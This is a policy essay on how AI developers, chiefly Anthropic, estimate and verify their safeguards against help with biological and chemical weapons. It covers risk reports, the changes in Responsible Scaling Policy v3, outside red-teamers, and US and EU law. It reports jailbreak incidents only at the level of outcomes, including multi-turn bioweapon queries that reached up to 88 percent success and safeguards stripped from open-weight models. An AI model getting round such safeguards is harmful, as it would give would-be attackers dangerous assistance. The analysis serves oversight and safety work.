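Anthropic concluded that it had made a "sufficiently strong case" that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also wrote that it was significantly uncertain about the risk its models posed, because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters, and it could test only harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Both statements can be true if the safeguards are good enough that the model's abilities don't matter.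 But Anthropic was slow to fix jailbreaks that were reported to it privately, which is evidence against the safeguards being that good.

The second Risk Report followed in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the risk rating for known weapons was retroactively raised after Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers, though it did not go above "low". Anthropic had therefore been more reassuring in February than the facts justified, because it did not know that one of its safeguards was off. A numerical model would also have understated the risk, because the same people would have supplied its inputs.

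The reports are also too infrequent to provide the continuous signal that Clymer and colleagues want. Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months, and thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covered events only up to 15 July. A public jailbreak could appear and cause serious harm between two editions, so the company has to rely on its internal monitoring to keep the risk down.

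### Objections to estimating the risk

Nobody knows how often people attempt such attacks. The misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 do not give a rate, because it described them as its most notable and novel examples, not typical misuse. Anthropic counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days, or roughly 425 a year at that pace, but it could not be sure that even the people in its detailed cases meant harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI systems increase overall chemical and biological risk.

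A developer can avoid the problem by limiting the relative increase in an attacker's chance of success, which does not depend on the number of attempts. In the invented example, the guarded model raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.69 percent, an increase of about 3.5 times. But the relative increase depends heavily on the success rate without the model, which hardly mattered before. If that rate were 0.02 percent, the guarded model would multiply it by 26, and if it were 2 percent, by only 1.2. The Active Site trial shows how hard it is to measure small success rates, even for harmless tasks. The public also can't tell from a relative limit how many attacks to expect.

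Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious inputs. But the effect of cautious inputs compounds quickly. In the example, the high end of the first three ranges gives about eight extra attacks a year, and the low end about one every 2,800 years. A developer that always used the high end would never release a capable model, and Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would "cry wolf". The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting attacks, because halving the share of attackers who get through halves the added risk regardless of the number of attempts.

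A related objection is that rare catastrophes give almost no feedback. At 0.098 extra attacks a year, a developer would have to wait about 30 years for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, there would be a 38 percent chance of a year without any, so a year without an attack is poor evidence that the estimate was right. Anthropic cites the difficulty of getting early warning as a reason for a preventive approach to novel weapons. It thinks chemical weapons are somewhat different, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities could detect the early ones.

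The best reply is to measure more frequent events, such as new jailbreaks, how long each one goes unfixed, and the number of accounts with repeated attempts after a refusal. Continuous red-teaming gives a developer some of these measurements. They can show that the safeguards are getting weaker before anyone is hurt, but they can't show whether the experts correctly estimated the number of attackers or their chance of success.

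Developers also choose the assumptions, and they have a product to sell. In the example, a company that put the share of successful evaders at 1 percent instead of 5 would report a fifth of the risk, and an outsider might be unable to show that it was wrong. Choosing the threshold gives the company still more freedom. Qualitative arguments leave similar room for optimism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another part of Anthropic's February report, on the danger that AI could automate research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" and found significant problems with its analytical rigour.

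METR could make that criticism because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and shared some unpublished material. A written safety case, unlike a bare assurance, gives critics something specific to dispute, but only in the parts they can see. In the February report, Anthropic expanded its list of threat variants from seven to eight and completely redacted the new one. It may have had a good security reason, but outsiders cannot judge whether a threat is unlikely when they don't know what it is.

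## Who checks the claim and what follows if it fails

If a developer can't show that its safeguards are good enough, the second half of the commitment applies and the developer delays deployment. It may have to stop work well before release, since Karnofsky thinks the commitment probably means pausing development once tests indicate that a model is getting close to the threshold. Sixteen companies accepted a version of this in 2024, agreeing that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

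Whoever judges the safeguards therefore also decides whether a company may sell a finished product. At present that is nearly always the company itself.

### From voluntary promises to rules

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described these policies as a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. A year later Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect such commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". He wanted governments to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

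He also sketched a timetable, starting from September 2024. Over the next one to two years, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments, and formal standards and third-party audits would start to matter. After about two years, around September 2026, policymakers might be able to turn proven practices into regulation. Laws did arrive roughly on that schedule, but they mostly govern what companies publish, and outside audits of safeguards are further behind.

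Karnofsky's escape clause for the period before regulation let a developer stop complying if someone who was not complying came close to building more capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's original wording, which was stricter. The developer had to believe that the risks from other companies' progress were unacceptably high and to have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

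An escape clause makes more sense for delays than for filters. If a rival is about to release a stronger model, a developer that waits loses customers and influence, and the public may be no safer. But the rival's release doesn't justify switching off classifiers that already work at a reasonable cost.

### The developer as judge

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that a third party also reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. This reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published a report on time, but doesn't have to decide whether the safeguards it describes are strong enough.

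The policy requires an outside review of the substance only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted its Risk Report. "Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, which takes far more capability than coaching a novice. The policy therefore may not require outside review for a model that is over the threshold for known weapons, even if its report is significantly redacted. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its current models required outside review, though it was running pilots. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

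Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing which requests the classifiers miss would help attackers. But Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for redacting, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

The table shows how much an outsider can establish about the main claims in a developer's reports.

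| Claim | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The filters are hard to beat | Attacks on the public product, where the usage rules allow them | Results of private bounties, whose participants sign non-disclosure agreements |
| The developer fixes jailbreaks quickly | Whether a published jailbreak still works | How long the developer took to fix jailbreaks reported privately |
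| The safeguards run everywhere | Whether the main public services block the same requests | Whether they run on internal and contractors' systems |
| Exempt users are legitimate | The published conditions for applicants | Who received exemptions and what they did with them |
| The remaining risk is low | Whether the published reasoning holds together | Redacted threats and the experts' private estimates |

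Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. Someone attacking the public version of Claude could not have discovered this. The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it.

Publishing a report still has some effect on the company that writes it. Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, says that staff considering a change to the classifiers or a new exemption have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This discourages changes that would look bad in the report, but it does less to address weaknesses that the company hasn't noticed or can leave out.

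### Outside testers

Some outsiders get more access than the public. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Private groups such as FAR.AI also report weaknesses to developers. These outsiders can test a safeguard while there is still time to change it, and a developer can show them material that would be dangerous to publish.

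The testers' results don't serve as the certificate Karnofsky described, because the UK institute has broken every system it tested and could not have certified any of them on his terms. In practice, a developer fixes what the testers find and then decides whether the remaining weaknesses are hard enough to exploit. The institute can advise against a release but has no legal power to stop it.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended giving regulators weak powers at first. Legislation is hard to revise, and a government that writes detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones. He suggested creating institutes that could publish reports and advice without hard enforcement, then adjusting their power according to how much credibility they earned. He also suggested laws that require third-party audits but leave the details of risk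 management to companies. Both ideas let regulators learn before they commit themselves, but in the meantime developers can ignore advice they don't like.

Testers also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If they contribute the full amount, two thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab has reason to scrutinise. The lab could still do good work, but its judgements on those developers' safeguards would be more convincing if the developers had no influence over its budget.

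### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, changed what happens when safeguards fall short. It removed language, quoted by Williams and Freund, that described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic promises regardless of what competitors do. Version 3.4 lists these protections as classifiers, access controls for exempt users, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor whose safeguards are clearly more effective, if the cost is comparable.

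The earlier policies also had escape clauses, which grew broader over time. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, Anthropic could also loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it could lower if others did not follow. Under the third version, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

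If someone published a universal jailbreak for a model that could guide a novice, and Anthropic couldn't fix it for months, the old policy would have required the company to restrict or withdraw the model unless it invoked the escape clause. The new policy requires it to maintain measures at least as strong as before and report on the risk. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even these promises. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

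### The reasons for the change

Besides its argument about competitors who carry on regardless, Anthropic said it had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade others that the danger was real, but this mostly did not happen. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. Longer studies finish only after stronger models are available. Anthropic added that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

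Karnofsky supports the change and led the work on it. He says he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company first adopted one, which would be around the time his Carnegie paper came out. He joined full-time in January 2025, four months after the paper, and has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. He is therefore defending his own work at a company in which his household has a financial interest, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

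He counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success for the old policy. Building filters that work in practice takes cooperation from people across a company who have other priorities, including those who run production systems, answer customers' complaints and deal with partners. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without a public goal, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

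His main complaint is about the next threshold. Everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring that a model had crossed it could force the company to pause, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. He expects assessments to be more honest now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause.

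Although the second half of the commitment is a promise to delay, Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the policies. They were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He doesn't believe that such a policy would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. He accepts what this implies for governments, writing that "We can't leave this up to the companies" is true.

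### The critics' case

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replies that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He acknowledges that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

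His own 2024 paper supports both sides. Its short definition says the developer will delay "if needed" and doesn't mention competitors, and the escape clause comes much later. A reader who saw only the definition would reasonably have taken the promise as unconditional.

Another objection, from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the new policy has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism", meaning no test that a model must pass before release. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without matching its new reports. They were still fairly positive overall, because they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

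Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is persuasive, but it supports outside evaluation at least as well as it supports removing the consequence of a failure. If a company finds it hard to judge its own model when the answer could stop a release, somebody else could judge it. Removing the consequence makes it easier to report a failure honestly, but the failure then no longer stops a release. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers need to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund think the company could do more to bring this about, for instance by committing to work with new auditing organisations.

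### What the law requires

A law can require a company to publish its safety plans, to follow them, or to have safeguards that withstand a stated amount of attack. None of the main American and European laws sets such an amount, for example a minimum number of hours of attack by experts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, but they choose the safeguards and decide how strong these need to be. Williams and Freund note that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The framework requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them.

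A company that promises little can easily comply with such a law. A company's voluntary and legal commitments may also be in different documents. Anthropic, for example, meets its statutory duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its scaling policy, so violating the scaling policy does not automatically break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors have to judge. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own plan might catch a lapse like the one on contractors' traffic. To judge whether the filters are strong enough, an auditor would need skilled red-teamers, access to the deployed system and a standard to measure it against.

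The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring results. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them adversarially and assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include help with CBRN weapons. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. A code of practice details how companies can comply. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, and to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

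This is the nearest legal equivalent to Karnofsky's delay clause. It is much less definite than a speed limit, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge a company's reasoning, but it has no agreed way to measure whether a safeguard falls short.

Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* reports that the US federal accord reached in September 2026 between President Trump and technology executives is not legally binding. That month, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked five cases of concerning biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, emphasised that the company had done so voluntarily and argued that there were no legal guardrails. The claim about guardrails is slightly too broad, since SB 53 was already in force. But SB 53 doesn't specify which requests a company must block, so the decision was still largely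 Anthropic's.

### What happened when safeguards fell short

The clearest government intervention came in June 2026, when the US restricted Claude Fable 5 after the reported jailbreak for cyberattacks. It used export controls, which let it stop access quickly but were not designed to set a standard for chatbots' safeguards.

Reports of weak safeguards against weapons help have had milder consequences. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cisco's researchers had got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 percent. Such a rate doesn't show that a novice could get accurate advice from start to finish. FAR.AI published its comparison the same month, and Google DeepMind disputed how much it showed about Gemini. Outside researchers can embarrass a company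 into improving its safeguards, but they can't make it withdraw a model.

Anthropic disclosed that it had been slow to fix privately reported jailbreaks and that its safeguards had lapsed on contractors' traffic. It announced no model withdrawal in either case. This may have been reasonable, since the jailbreaks were not public and the contractors were not ordinary consumers, but Anthropic again decided for itself how to respond to a failure of its own safeguards.

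Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked is a better example of the delay clause, although the company did not describe it that way. In effect, it delayed the release of one subject while selling access to the model for others. A developer under commercial pressure is more likely to accept a partial delay than a complete one, provided its filters can separate the dangerous subject from everything else.

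A developer cannot use any of these responses after publishing a model's weights, because it can no longer delay the release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team also found the safeguards on such models easy and cheap to remove.

Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Her team therefore recommends several further defences, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early and responding quickly to an attack. Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress in June for stricter legal controls on such orders. Screening would work even against someone who had already got the advice, whichever model it came from.
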